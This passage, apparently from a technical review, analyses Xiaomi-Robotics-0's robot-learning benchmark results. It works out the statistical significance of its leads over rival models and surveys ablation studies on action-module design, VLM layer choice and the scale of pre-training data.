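The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast with Xiaomi's own results. The RoboDojo demonstrations total 17.9 hours for 18 tasks, or about one hour per task, while Xiaomi had 338 hours for Lego, 400 for towels and 20 for the earbuds. Chen and colleagues also trained each model only once per robot, and as an outside team they may not have found the best settings for a model that few people had used before. Still, 7 successes against 23 is a large gap, and one hour of demonstrations is closer than 400 to what a small laboratory can record.

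The model did much better on easier tasks. It succeeded in about 71% of trials on Sujit and colleagues' four kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer. A laboratory considering the model should therefore test it on a task close to the one it will be used for and, going by the RoboDojo results, compare it with π0.5.

Other people have taken an interest in the model. In May 2026, Xiaomi's Hugging Face page listed 668 downloads of the pre-trained checkpoint and 547 of the LIBERO one, while none of the other four reached 100. Downloads don't show how many people ran the model on a robot, but the pre-trained checkpoint is useful mainly as a starting point for further training.

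Xiaomi has since moved to a successor model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and built the system for its apartment pilot on it. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) describes the pilot as covering more than 50 different tasks in three rooms. TechNode reported that the newer model also comes with code for everything from real-robot post-training to deployment. A laboratory starting today could therefore follow much the same procedure with it.

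## Reading the simulation scores

A simulator can run thousands of attempts without anyone resetting the scene, so most comparisons between open robot models rely on simulated tests. When Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came out, it had the highest average in Xiaomi's tables on three widely used benchmarks: LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. Only some of those leads are too large to be luck. But the model scores well below π0.5 on a newer, harder benchmark.

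### What the robot has to do

**LIBERO** has four suites of ten tasks each for a simulated robot arm. According to *PAIR* (2026), Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects the arm handles, Goal varies what the arm should do with them, and Long requires longer sequences of movements. A model normally gets 50 attempts at each task, or 2,000 in all, and its score is the percentage that succeed.

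*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reports suite scores of 98.8%, 100%, 98.8% and 97.2%. These are consistent with the usual 500 attempts per suite, which would give 494, 500, 494 and 486 successes. The total would then be 1,974 out of 2,000, or 98.7%.

**CALVIN** has four simulated environments, A to D. The robot receives a chain of five instructions, and the chain ends at the first failure. The score is the average number of tasks completed over 1,000 chains. If *L* is the number completed in one chain, then

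$$\text{average length} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} P(L \ge k)$$

Xiaomi's model, trained in A, B and C and tested in D, completed at least one task in 100% of chains, two in 98.3%, three in 96.0%, four in 92.6% and all five in 88.1%. These add up to an average of 4.75 tasks completed per chain. If every task were equally hard, the 88.1% would mean a success rate of about 97.5% per task.

**SimplerEnv** uses simulated versions of real scenes to test models trained on recordings of real robots. The Google robot has four tasks, such as picking up a Coke can and putting an apple in a drawer. The "Visual Matching" setting makes the simulated scenes look as much like the real ones as possible, while "Variant Aggregation" changes the simulated scenes' appearance. The WidowX arm has four other tasks, including stacking blocks and putting a carrot on a plate.

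| Test | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Closest rival in Xiaomi's tables | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.7% | EO-1, 98.2% | OpenVLA-OFT, 97.1%; π0.5, 96.9% |
| CALVIN, familiar environment | 4.80 tasks | FLOWER, 4.67 | UniVLA, 4.63 |
| CALVIN, new environment | 4.75 tasks | FLOWER, 4.53 | UniVLA, 4.41 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, Visual Matching | 85.5% | EO-1, 76.5% | π0, 71.4% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, Variant Aggregation | 74.7% | EO-1, 63.0% | π0, 54.7% |
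| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 79.2% | EO-1, 72.7% | π0, 69.2% |

The scores in Xiaomi's column come from the five separately trained simulation checkpoints, so they don't show that one set of weights can achieve them all.

Three of the averages for competing models also don't match the scores they summarise. EO-1's four LIBERO scores average 98.4%, not the listed 98.2%. The success rates for FLOWER, a VLA designed for efficiency, add up to 4.74 and 4.49 tasks, not the listed 4.67 and 4.53.

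### Which leads are larger than chance

A model that succeeds 80% of the time won't succeed in exactly 80 of every 100 attempts. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* attempts, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Xiaomi's four WidowX scores are 95.8%, 62.5%, 75.0% and 83.3%. They are consistent with 23, 15, 18 and 20 successes in 24 attempts each, or 76 out of 96 overall (79.2%). The standard error on the overall score is about 4.1 percentage points, and the 6.5-point lead over EO-1 is only about six successes out of 96.

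EO-1's score has its own error. Its WidowX percentages don't fit 24 attempts per task, but they do fit 7, 6, 9 and 10 successes in 11. If EO-1 had only 44 attempts, its standard error is 6.7 points. The standard error of the lead combines the two:

$$\sqrt{4.1^2 + 6.7^2} \approx 7.9 \text{ points}$$

A common rule of thumb is to take a lead seriously when it is at least twice its standard error. The lead over EO-1 would be smaller than that even if EO-1's score had no error. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, also lists a model from March 2026 with the same 79.2% average.

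The Google robot tests are much larger. In Visual Matching, the scores of both Xiaomi's model and EO-1 are consistent with 300, 240, 216 and 108 attempts at the four tasks. For CALVIN, the standard error can be calculated from the number of chains that ended after each task.

| Xiaomi's lead over | Size of lead | Standard error of lead | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 on LIBERO | 0.3 to 0.5 points | 0.4 | Unclear |
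| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO | 1.6 points | 0.5 | Yes |
| π0.5 on LIBERO | 1.8 points | 0.5 | Yes |
| FLOWER on CALVIN, familiar environment | 0.07 to 0.13 tasks | 0.04 | Depends on which FLOWER average is right |
| FLOWER on CALVIN, new environment | 0.22 to 0.26 tasks | 0.04 | Yes |
| EO-1 on the Google robot, Visual Matching | 9.0 points | 2.1 | Yes |
| EO-1 on the Google robot, Variant Aggregation | 11.7 points | Under 2 | Yes |
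| EO-1 on WidowX | 6.5 points | 4.1 to 7.9 | Unclear |

The LIBERO rows are based on the assumption that every model made 2,000 attempts, and the Variant Aggregation row on the assumption that Xiaomi ran as many attempts as EO-1's percentages imply. Where the table gives a lead as a range, one end is calculated from the printed average and the other from the recalculated average.

These errors account only for chance variation between attempts. Training the same model again with a different random seed could also change its score, and so could choosing the best of several checkpoints. Scores also vary when the same checkpoint is tested again. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) describes running two models on the same 1,000 CALVIN chains with three random seeds. The average lengths had standard deviations of 0.040 and 0.065 tasks, at least as large as the errors in the table.

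Sujit and colleagues ran the released LIBERO checkpoint, which provides a partial check on Xiaomi's reported scores. They measured 96.8% on long tasks, close to Xiaomi's 97.2%. On short tasks they measured 97.3%, while Xiaomi's other three suites average 99.2%. If the short tasks are the same as those in the three suites, a different test set-up can lower the score by about as much as Xiaomi's lead over π0.5.

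### Moving the camera or changing the task

The scenes in ordinary LIBERO tests closely resemble those in the training demonstrations. LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. Researchers normally test models on its 10,030 variants without further training.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
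|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| W³H-VLA | 98.9% | 88.2% |

The ABot-M0 result comes from *RoboSeed* (2026), which used one checkpoint for both tests. W³H-VLA, from *Beyond Which* (November 2026), scores slightly higher than Xiaomi's model on LIBERO but well below it on CALVIN, with 4.46 tasks to Xiaomi's 4.75.

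Xiaomi doesn't report a LIBERO-Plus score. Sujit and colleagues report results between 70% and 76% on LIBERO+, which appears to be the same benchmark. Those results would put the model near OpenVLA-OFT and behind the newer models.

Success rates vary widely with the kind of change, which the average doesn't show. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 93.3% of the time with a new background, but only 56.4% with a new camera viewpoint and 31.9% when the arm started in a different position. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests changes to the hardware set-up, moving the camera cut π0.5's success on the Spatial suite from 98.4% to 75.2%, while turning the camera had almost no effect. A laboratory that can't mount its cameras where they were during training will probably need new demonstrations.

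*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) makes the test stricter by changing the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. It argues that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect "rote memorization". Suppose every training demonstration in one scene ends with a bowl on a plate. A model can then learn to make that movement whenever it receives images of the scene, whatever the instruction. The original LIBERO test would count this as success, but the model would fail if asked to do something else in the same scene.

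W³H-VLA's fall from 98.9% on LIBERO to 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO supports that argument, though memorisation may not explain all of the drop. Some changes also make a task physically harder, for example by putting an object where the arm can barely reach it. *RoboSeed* similarly warns about comparing the categories in LIBERO-Plus.

### RoboDojo

RoboDojo includes simulated tests as well as the real-robot tests in which Xiaomi's model did badly. In simulation, a two-armed robot attempts 42 tasks of five kinds, again scored out of 100 with partial credit. The overall score is the average of the scores for the five kinds, so a kind with more tasks doesn't count for more.

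Chen and colleagues gave 30 models the same 20.7 hours of data, made up of 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks. The eight "Open" tasks have no demonstrations, so a model has to combine skills from other tasks to follow the instruction. For comparison, three expert operators steered the simulated robot by hand.

| Kind of task | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
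| Generalization: changed scenes and objects | 7.4 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 90.1 |
| Precision: for example, inserting tubes | 8.4 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 68.1 |
| Long-Horizon: many dependent steps | 13.5 | 23.5 | 38.4 | 83.6 |
| Memory: information no longer in view | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 75.3 |
| Open: instructions without demonstrations | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 85.1 |
| Average score | 6.9 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 80.4 |
| Success rate | 4.2% | 6.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% |

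Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came sixth. Chen and colleagues trained most models three times and ran 50 attempts per task with each trained version, for a total of 6,300 attempts per model. The percentages for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 are consistent with that total and imply 273 and 450 successes, respectively. π0.5's success rate is 2.8 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.4, so its lead is clear. That lead is also more reliable than Xiaomi's leads on the older benchmarks because it rests on several training runs.

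Half the attempts at the Generalization tasks take place in randomised scenes, with different lighting, backgrounds and target objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 13.8 in the standard scenes and 1.05 in the randomised ones, a drop of 92%. π0.5 fell from 20.9 to 5.8, a drop of 72%.

The model often completes part of a task before it fails. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) describes an automatic way to judge how far a robot gets through a task. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 got a quarter of the way in 55% of simulated attempts, halfway in 33% and three-quarters of the way in 18%. It finished in 3.8%, which is close to Chen and colleagues' 4.2%.

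The successor raised the average score to 20.07, and by 4 August 2026 it was second among the trained models in *XPolicyLab* (2026), behind G0.5, which scored 20.23. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had dropped to tenth. The successor's weakest results relative to the experts are on Memory and Open tasks. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the Memory score is weak because the model received no earlier images in this test and so had no record of anything that had left the cameras' view.

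### What a near-perfect LIBERO score can't distinguish

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are almost tied on LIBERO, with 97.1% and 96.9%, but on RoboDojo π0.5 scores 11.4 and OpenVLA-OFT scores 0.2. Some of that gap may be because OpenVLA-OFT was developed from a model for one arm, or because the settings didn't suit it. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scores higher than π0.5 on LIBERO but lower on RoboDojo.

Xiaomi's score is also so close to the maximum that a perfect model would beat it by only 1.3 points. W³H-VLA's lead of 0.2 points amounts to four attempts in 2,000. Confirming a real difference of that size would take about 24,000 attempts per model, twelve times the usual number.

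LIBERO is still useful for checking an installation, but a score of 98% or 99% is little help in deciding whether to use Xiaomi-Robotics-0 or another recent model on a new robot.

### RoboCasa365

Models still have plenty of room to improve on RoboCasa365. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. The robot is one arm on a wheeled base. The leaderboard uses 50 of the tasks, of which 18 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer. Another 16 combine skills in ways that the training demonstrations show, and 16 use combinations that the demonstrations don't contain.

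| Model | Single skills | Familiar combinations | New combinations | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 16.9% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% | 46.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% | 57.4% |
| Paimon-0 | 79.3% | 55.8% | 36.7% | 58.1% |
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.5% | 58.8% | 45.2% | 64.4% |

Xiaomi hasn't reported a RoboCasa365 score for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Its successor's main gain over ABot-M0.6, the previous best, was on new combinations, where its success rate was four times as high.

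Versions of Xiaomi's report on the successor give its overall result as either 57.4% or 57.6%. The three group scores support the lower number:

$$\frac{18 \times 80.2 + 16 \times 57.1 + 16 \times 32.1}{50} \approx 57.4$$

The difference is small compared with the sampling error. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers use 30 attempts per task when they retest a model. With 1,500 attempts, the standard error on 57.4% is about 1.3 points. Paimon-0's 0.7-point lead over Xiaomi-Robotics-1 could therefore be due to chance, but Awomo-0.5I's 7-point lead is clear.

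Other published scores follow different rules. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reports 62.6% overall and 56.3% on the "unseen" combinations, both after fine-tuning on the 50 target tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had no demonstrations of those combinations, so the two results don't measure the same ability.

### Language models as robot controllers

By the end of October 2026, agents had replaced standalone VLAs at the top of the RoboDojo scores. In these agents, a general-purpose language model reads camera images and controls the robot by calling software tools or writing code. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng et al., 2026) lists the agent Q0-Preview at the top of the official RoboDojo table of 30 October, with a score of 74.2. The best entry that the paper doesn't describe as an agent, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, scored 42.6, about twice the score of Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

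Gao and colleagues' own agent, which uses GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 59.3% of attempts on RoboCasa365 and 78.3% on LIBERO-PRO without task-specific guidance. About a page of written advice per task, drawn from earlier attempts, raised these rates to 85.6% and 96.7%. The best VLA on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard scored 53%. An agent can also direct a VLA instead of replacing it. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) combines an agent with a frozen robot model and reaches 77.0% on RoboCasa365.

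The language model doesn't have to be proprietary. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) scored 31.4 on RoboDojo with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and no robot demonstrations. Their test had only 252 attempts, but their lead over Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in success rate (25.0% against 13.9%) is about four times its standard error.

Yuan and colleagues' agent scored 54.7 on Memory tasks and 46.7 on Open tasks, while the VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, scored 7.8 and 3.9. A language model can keep a record of what has happened and work out an unfamiliar instruction. But the agent scored lower than the VLA on Precision tasks (10.2 against 26.7) and Long-Horizon tasks (23.8 against 38.4).

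These scores also leave out the time a robot takes to decide. Yuan and colleagues allowed up to three hours per attempt. Gao and colleagues paused the simulation while the language model worked, but a real object, such as a falling towel, keeps moving while an agent writes code.

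## Testing whether the two-part design is what helps

A ranking of released models can't show whether joining a VLM to a separate action module helps. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5, for example, differ in their VLMs, pre-training data and training methods, and any of these could explain why one outperforms the other.

The same model can get different scores depending on who trained and tuned it. Xiaomi lists π0 at 69.2% on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks, while Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) list it at 27.1% in *StarVLA-α*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 60.4% in *VLM4VLA* after retraining it with one camera and no proprioceptive state. The 42.1-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is more than six times Xiaomi's lead over EO-1 on the same tasks.

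A fair test would train Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct several times on the same data, changing only the action module or the way it reads the VLM. Cai and colleagues' comparisons don't do this, because their three real-robot versions share one architecture and π0.5 differs in too many other ways. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) describes the same problem in research on whether the action module's errors should change the VLM, where studies "also differ in training recipes, initialization, and data".

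Other groups have run fairer tests, though on their own data and with designs that only partly match Xiaomi's.

### Four action modules on one VLM

Ye and colleagues attached four kinds of action output to Qwen3-VL-4B and trained each version in the same way. None had robot pre-training, and training on the tasks also updated the VLM's weights. One version outputs FAST tokens. Another, their default, uses a small network to regress movements directly from the vector of a single added token. The other two generate movements by flow matching in a separate transformer, one in the style of GR00T and the other of π0.

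| Action output | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, WidowX | SimplerEnv, Google robot | RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | RoboCasa-GR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | 96.4% | 35.6% | 60.1% | 83.2% | 45.0% |
| Regression | 97.9% | 64.6% | 76.0% | 88.3% | 53.8% |
| GR00T style | 98.1% | 65.3% | 75.3% | 88.5% | 52.8% |
| π0 style | 97.3% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 88.8% | 48.9% |

The Google robot column shows Visual Matching scores. RoboCasa-GR1 is a set of 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid. The LIBERO averages are recalculated from the four suite scores because the printed averages are up to 1.4 points too high.

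The token version did worst on every benchmark, which supports Xiaomi's choice of continuous movements. But the three continuous versions nearly tied on most tests, even though one uses a small network with no noise or refinement steps and the other two use full action modules. On WidowX, they were within 1.3 points of each other, or about one success if each made the usual 96 attempts.

Only the RoboCasa-GR1 benchmark shows a clear difference between the designs, with the π0-style module scoring 4.9 points below regression. *ABot-M0* (2026), which describes another robot model built on Qwen3-VL-4B, lists scores for Qwen3 versions of the same four designs in the same order. Three of these scores are exactly 5.0 points below Ye and colleagues', so the two sets may not be independent.

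The π0-style module is an imperfect stand-in for Xiaomi's. According to *StarVLA* (2026), which describes the code behind these tests, the π0-style module reads vectors from several VLM layers through cross-attention, whereas Xiaomi's reads stored keys and values. Letting the VLM's weights change also gives a simple action module an advantage it wouldn't have with Xiaomi's frozen VLM, because the VLM can itself learn most of what the task requires.

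The RoboDojo benchmark provides a rough check on Xiaomi's own model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports RoboDojo scores of 6.9 for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and 6.4 for the regression model StarVLA-α. Both models start from Qwen3-VL-4B (StarVLA-α does so by default), and both trained on the benchmark's demonstrations. Xiaomi's model also had a separate action module and pre-training on 200 million robot timesteps, which together added half a point. Poorly chosen settings could have held either model back, but this is weak evidence for the more complicated design.

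### Predicting the movement instead of the direction

What the action module outputs may matter more than how it connects to the VLM. Xiaomi's outputs a direction, *v*, from noise towards a movement. ABot-M0's outputs an estimate of the finished movement, â, and the software calculates the direction from it:

$$v = \frac{\hat a - \tilde a}{1-\tau}$$

In the earlier example, the unfinished value was −0.18 at τ = 0.4. If the module estimates the finished movement as 0.3, the direction is (0.3 + 0.18) / 0.6 = 0.8, the same as before. A perfect network would do equally well predicting the movement or the direction. Real networks make errors, though, and movements may be easier to learn because they follow more regular patterns than noise does.

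On LIBERO-Plus, the developers compared predicting the movement with predicting the direction, using the same pre-trained VLM and action modules of 160 million parameters. With chunks of 8 movements, predicting the movement scored 71.0% and predicting the direction 69.3%. With chunks of 30, the scores were 62.8% and 45.7%.

Xiaomi also uses chunks of length 30 for towel folding, so its choice of output could be reducing its success there. The drop may differ in size, though, because LIBERO-Plus consists mostly of short tasks that don't suit long chunks, and Xiaomi's action module is larger. Xiaomi's next model still predicts the direction.

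### Changing the VLM instead

Zhang and colleagues kept the action method fixed and changed the VLM. An earlier study, RoboVLMs, also compared several VLMs, but Zhang and colleagues say it implemented them inconsistently. Their design adds a small regression network, similar to Ye and colleagues' default, that increases the number of parameters by less than 1%.

They also retrained π0, which starts from PaliGemma, under matching conditions. Of these experiments, the comparison between π0 and PaliGemma plus the small network comes closest to testing a mixture-of-transformers against a model with no action module.

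| Model | CALVIN, new environment | SimplerEnv, WidowX | LIBERO, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (PaliGemma with an action module) | 3.51 tasks | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| PaliGemma with the small network | 3.51 tasks | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Kosmos-2 with the small network | 3.10 tasks | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B with the small network | 4.14 tasks | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with the small network | 3.94 tasks | 56.3% | 44.4% |
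| Qwen3-VL-8B with the small network | 4.04 tasks | 58.3% | 46.2% |

Adding the action module made no difference on CALVIN, whereas replacing PaliGemma with a Qwen model raised the score by 0.4 to 0.6 tasks. On WidowX, the module's 5-point lead amounts to five successes in 96 attempts, which could easily be luck.

However, no VLM was best on all three benchmarks. Kosmos-2, the smallest, came last on CALVIN but tied for first on WidowX. Scores on general question-answering tests correlated with performance on CALVIN but not on the other two benchmarks, so Qwen3-VL's strong general scores are a weak reason to use it in a robot.

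The test was probably unfavourable to the action module. Zhang and colleagues used a single camera and removed the proprioceptive state, which only the action module receives in Xiaomi's model. They also trained the two PaliGemma models with different losses. Each score is the best from several checkpoints and ways of executing a chunk, which favours lucky results.

Another of their experiments is directly relevant to Xiaomi's decision to freeze the VLM. Freezing the vision encoder while training Qwen3-VL-4B for the WidowX tasks reduced success from 56.3% to 27.6%. They repeated the test after training the VLM to predict FAST tokens from recordings of real robots. When this earlier training included the vision encoder, success with a frozen encoder rose to 45.7%, recovering about 63% of the loss. When it included only the language model, success was 28.0%, hardly better than without the earlier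 training.

So it makes sense to train the VLM on movements before freezing it, as Xiaomi did, but only if the training includes the vision encoder. The recovery was also incomplete, and the language model in these models was still trainable, while Xiaomi froze the whole VLM during this part of pre-training.

### Which layers the action module should read

ABot-M0 reports the test closest to Xiaomi's design. It connects a 16-layer diffusion transformer to a Qwen3-VL-4B already trained on robot data, and varies which of the VLM's layers the diffusion transformer reads. On LIBERO-Plus, the model scored 71.0% when the diffusion transformer read only the last layer, 69.0% when it read a layer about 70% of the way through the VLM, and 67.4% when it read the last 16 layers, the ones Xiaomi uses.

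Reading the last 16 layers instead of only the last one lowered the score by 3.6 points, which is several times the standard error of the difference if each score covers all 10,030 variants. The score fell by nearly 10 points when the arm started in an unfamiliar position, but rose by 3 points under changed lighting.

In *Rho*, Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference with a 4.7-billion-parameter VLM from Microsoft. Success on RoboEval, a set of eight simulated two-armed tasks, was 60.5% when each layer of the action module read a different VLM layer and 67.3% when every layer read the same one. Each score comes from 2,400 attempts, so chance in the attempts can't explain the gap. But the repeated tests used the same trained models, so the gap could still partly reflect a lucky or unlucky training run.

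A model with many connections between its VLM and its action module may not need most of them. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes removing connections from MolmoBot-DROID, whose action module reads the VLM at 36 layers. The paper's scores are averages over three simulated tests of 1,000 attempts each.

| Layers with a connection | Further training | Success |
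|---|---|---|
| All 36 | None | 46.9% |
| 23 to 25 | None | 46.7% |
| 24 only | None | 45.6% |
| 24 only | 50,000 steps | 44.5% |
| 12 only | 50,000 steps | 17.8% |

Three connections worked as well as 36, and even one was nearly as good. The layers that mattered were about two-thirds of the way through, within layers 21 to 36, which Xiaomi's module reads. Layer 12, which Xiaomi leaves out, was a poor substitute even after further training.

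These results all indicate that one well-chosen layer can be enough, but the choice of layer differs. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) reports that middle layers work better than deep ones, and the released Rho model reads layer 14 of 32, while ABot-M0 did best with the last layer.

Differences in the VLMs' earlier training probably explain much of the conflict between these results. VLA-Adapter started from VLMs that had never been trained on robot data and whose last layers mainly serve to produce words. ABot-M0's VLM had already been trained to output movements, which would have encouraged its last layers to represent them. Xiaomi's VLM resembles ABot-M0's in this respect, so ABot-M0's result is the better guide.

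More connections might still help Xiaomi's model because its VLM is frozen, though nobody has tested this on that model. In the ABot-M0 and Rho tests, training could move useful information into whichever layer the module read. Training can't do this in a frozen VLM, so reading 16 layers gives the module more places to find the information.

A method from the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks, could help. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes how the team let each action layer of π0.5 learn its own mixture of the VLM's 18 layers. For the keys, the mixture is

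$$K'_i = \sum_{j=1}^{18} w_{ij} K_j + b_i$$

where *i* is the action layer, *j* is the VLM layer, the weights *w* are single numbers and *b* is a learned offset. The values get a separate set of weights. At the start, each action layer reads only its usual partner. After training, the weights leaned slightly towards the last VLM layer, though the team thought that this could be noise.

Xiaomi's model would need only 16 × 36 × 2 = 1,152 such weights, plus the offsets. If some layers before layer 21 gained large weights and success improved, that would suggest Xiaomi's cut-off discards something useful. Small weights would be less conclusive, because an action module that has already learned to use certain layers is unlikely to switch to others.

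### How wide and how deep

By late 2025, action modules ranged from about 100 million to over a billion parameters. *Freeze, Share, Shrink* (2025) calls the question of whether they need that capacity "unexplored". Bagaria and colleagues have since studied this question by varying the shape of Rho's action module. They pre-trained each version on the same 15% of their data, then trained it for 40,000 steps on the RoboEval tasks.

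| Width | Heads | Entries per head | Layers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 61.7% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 16 | 64.0% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 32 | 64.2% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 16 | 62.3% |
| 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 16 | 67.3% |

Doubling the depth raised the score by 0.2 points, while doubling the width and the number of heads raised it by 3.3. The difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the larger gain is probably real. It came mainly from tasks that need precise contact, such as stacking blocks or putting a book on a shelf.

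The action module's parameter count mattered much less than its shape. The widest model in the table has 1.65 billion parameters in its action module. Bagaria and colleagues cut this to 542 million by sharing the adaptive-normalisation weights between layers, using fewer key-value heads and removing four layers. The success rate fell only from 67.3% to 67.1%.

Xiaomi's action module probably has the shape in the second row, with 16 layers that are 1,024 wide. Its heads must have 128 entries to match Qwen's keys, and 128 was also the best size in this test. If the results carry over, Xiaomi would gain more from a wider module than from a deeper one.

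A wider module needn't be much slower either. An RTX 4090 would take about 5 milliseconds to read 542 million parameters five times, compared with less than 3 for Xiaomi's module. The card would also run 12 layers in sequence instead of 16, though each of Rho's layers has an extra attention step.

These differences seem to contradict the near-tie between Ye and colleagues' action modules, but the choice of benchmark probably explains part of the discrepancy. The narrow and wide versions of Rho's module scored 97.3% and 97.8% on LIBERO, so an easy benchmark like this one would have hidden the benefit here too.

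Rho's experiments also show that a poor connection between the VLM and the action layers can lower success about as much as a modest amount of pre-training raises it. Skipping pre-training lowered RoboEval success by 6.3 points, from 67.3% to 61.0%. Reading a different VLM layer at each action layer lowered it by 6.8 points.

### What Xiaomi kept in its next model

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 keeps most of its predecessor's architecture, including the Qwen3-VL model, the diffusion transformer that reads its KV cache, the five flow-matching steps and adaptive normalisation.

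Joint training and a deeper action module, with 36 layers instead of 16, bring the model closer to the usual mixture-of-transformers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes that design as having equal depth in both parts and says developers prefer it for joint training. They tend to choose cross-attention when the action module has to be small or fast, and small size and speed were Xiaomi's priorities the first time.

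The VLM still predicts candidate chunks during training. Xiaomi now says the purpose is to speed up training, but its report doesn't include a run without these predictions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Judging by the other experiments, a deeper action module isn't clearly better. Rho gained almost nothing from doubling the depth at the same width, and MolmoBot-DROID needed only three of its 36 connections. Xiaomi may have chosen the deeper module for other reasons, such as simpler code or more stable joint training, but it doesn't compare the two depths.

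### More data and larger models

Xiaomi measured the effect of data while keeping the architecture fixed. It pre-trained copies of the 5-billion-parameter model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then post-trained each copy on the same robot data. It tested them on four household tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in homes and with objects that were new to the models.

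| Model | Pre-training data | Real-robot success |
|---|---|---|
| 5B | None | 26% |
| 5B | 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5B | 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 5B | 20,000 hours | 75% |
| 2B | 20,000 hours | 61% |
| 10B | 20,000 hours | 79% |

More than half of the 49-point gain came from the first 2,500 hours. The benefit was shrinking, but the last doubling of hours still added 6 points. On the shoe task, the model without this pre-training never succeeded, while the one with 20,000 hours succeeded 75% of the time.

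Growing the model from 2 to 5 billion parameters added 14 points, and doubling it from there added 4. Similarly, moving from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen VLM to a 4-billion one raised the WidowX success of Ye and colleagues' regression model by 18.1 points, while going up to 8 billion added less than a point more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, though, the smallest Qwen3-VL did best on two of the three benchmarks, so a larger VLM doesn't reliably improve a robot's performance.

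Xiaomi's 4-point gain from the largest model may be due to chance. The three model sizes succeeded on 58%, 75% and 92% of shoe trials, which is consistent with 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If each model made 100 attempts across all four tasks, its overall score would have a standard error of about 4 points.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the model should grow, because Xiaomi enlarged both at once. From the 5B to the 10B version, the VLM grew from 4.4 to 8.8 billion parameters, while the action module grew from 0.6 to 1.5 billion and doubled in width to 2,048. Rho's results suggest that the wider action module could account for some of the improvement.

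Robot pre-training helped here, but it can also do harm. When Ye and colleagues pre-trained their regression model on Open X-Embodiment before fine-tuning it on 1,000 demonstrations per task, its RoboCasa-GR1 score fell from 53.8% to 27.8%.

The match between the two kinds of data probably matters most. Pre-training on other RoboTwin recordings raised Ye and colleagues' RoboTwin score from 50.3% to 79.7% when they had only 50 demonstrations per task. Xiaomi described arm movements in the same coordinates for its handheld grippers and its robots, so moving a gripper forward produces similar numbers on both. It also post-trained on robot data before testing.

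### How much of the gain is architecture

Xiaomi compared its two models on four new tasks, with ten trials of each. After training on 36 hours of demonstrations in total, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 averaged 75% and π0.5 averaged 40%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 70% of trials at refilling a printer, while neither Xiaomi-Robotics-0 nor π0.5 exceeded 20%. It succeeded in 80% of trials at loading laundry, a task Xiaomi-Robotics-0 never finished.

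The new model trained on far more data than its predecessor, whose 200 million timesteps amount to about 1,850 hours at 30 timesteps a second. The new model trained on more than 100,000 hours of gripper recordings, over 50 times as many, and then on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data.

Most of the improvement probably came from the data. Without the gripper recordings, the new architecture succeeded only 26% of the time in unfamiliar homes, and adding 20,000 hours of them nearly tripled that rate. The final model trained on five times as many hours, but Xiaomi's scaling tests stop at 20,000, so they don't show what the additional hours contributed.

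None of this measures how much the new architecture contributed. The older design might have reached 75% with the same 20,000 hours, or it might have levelled off much earlier because its VLM stayed frozen. To find out, Xiaomi would have to train the 16-layer action module on those hours twice, once with the VLM frozen and once with both parts trained together, and give both versions the same post-training.
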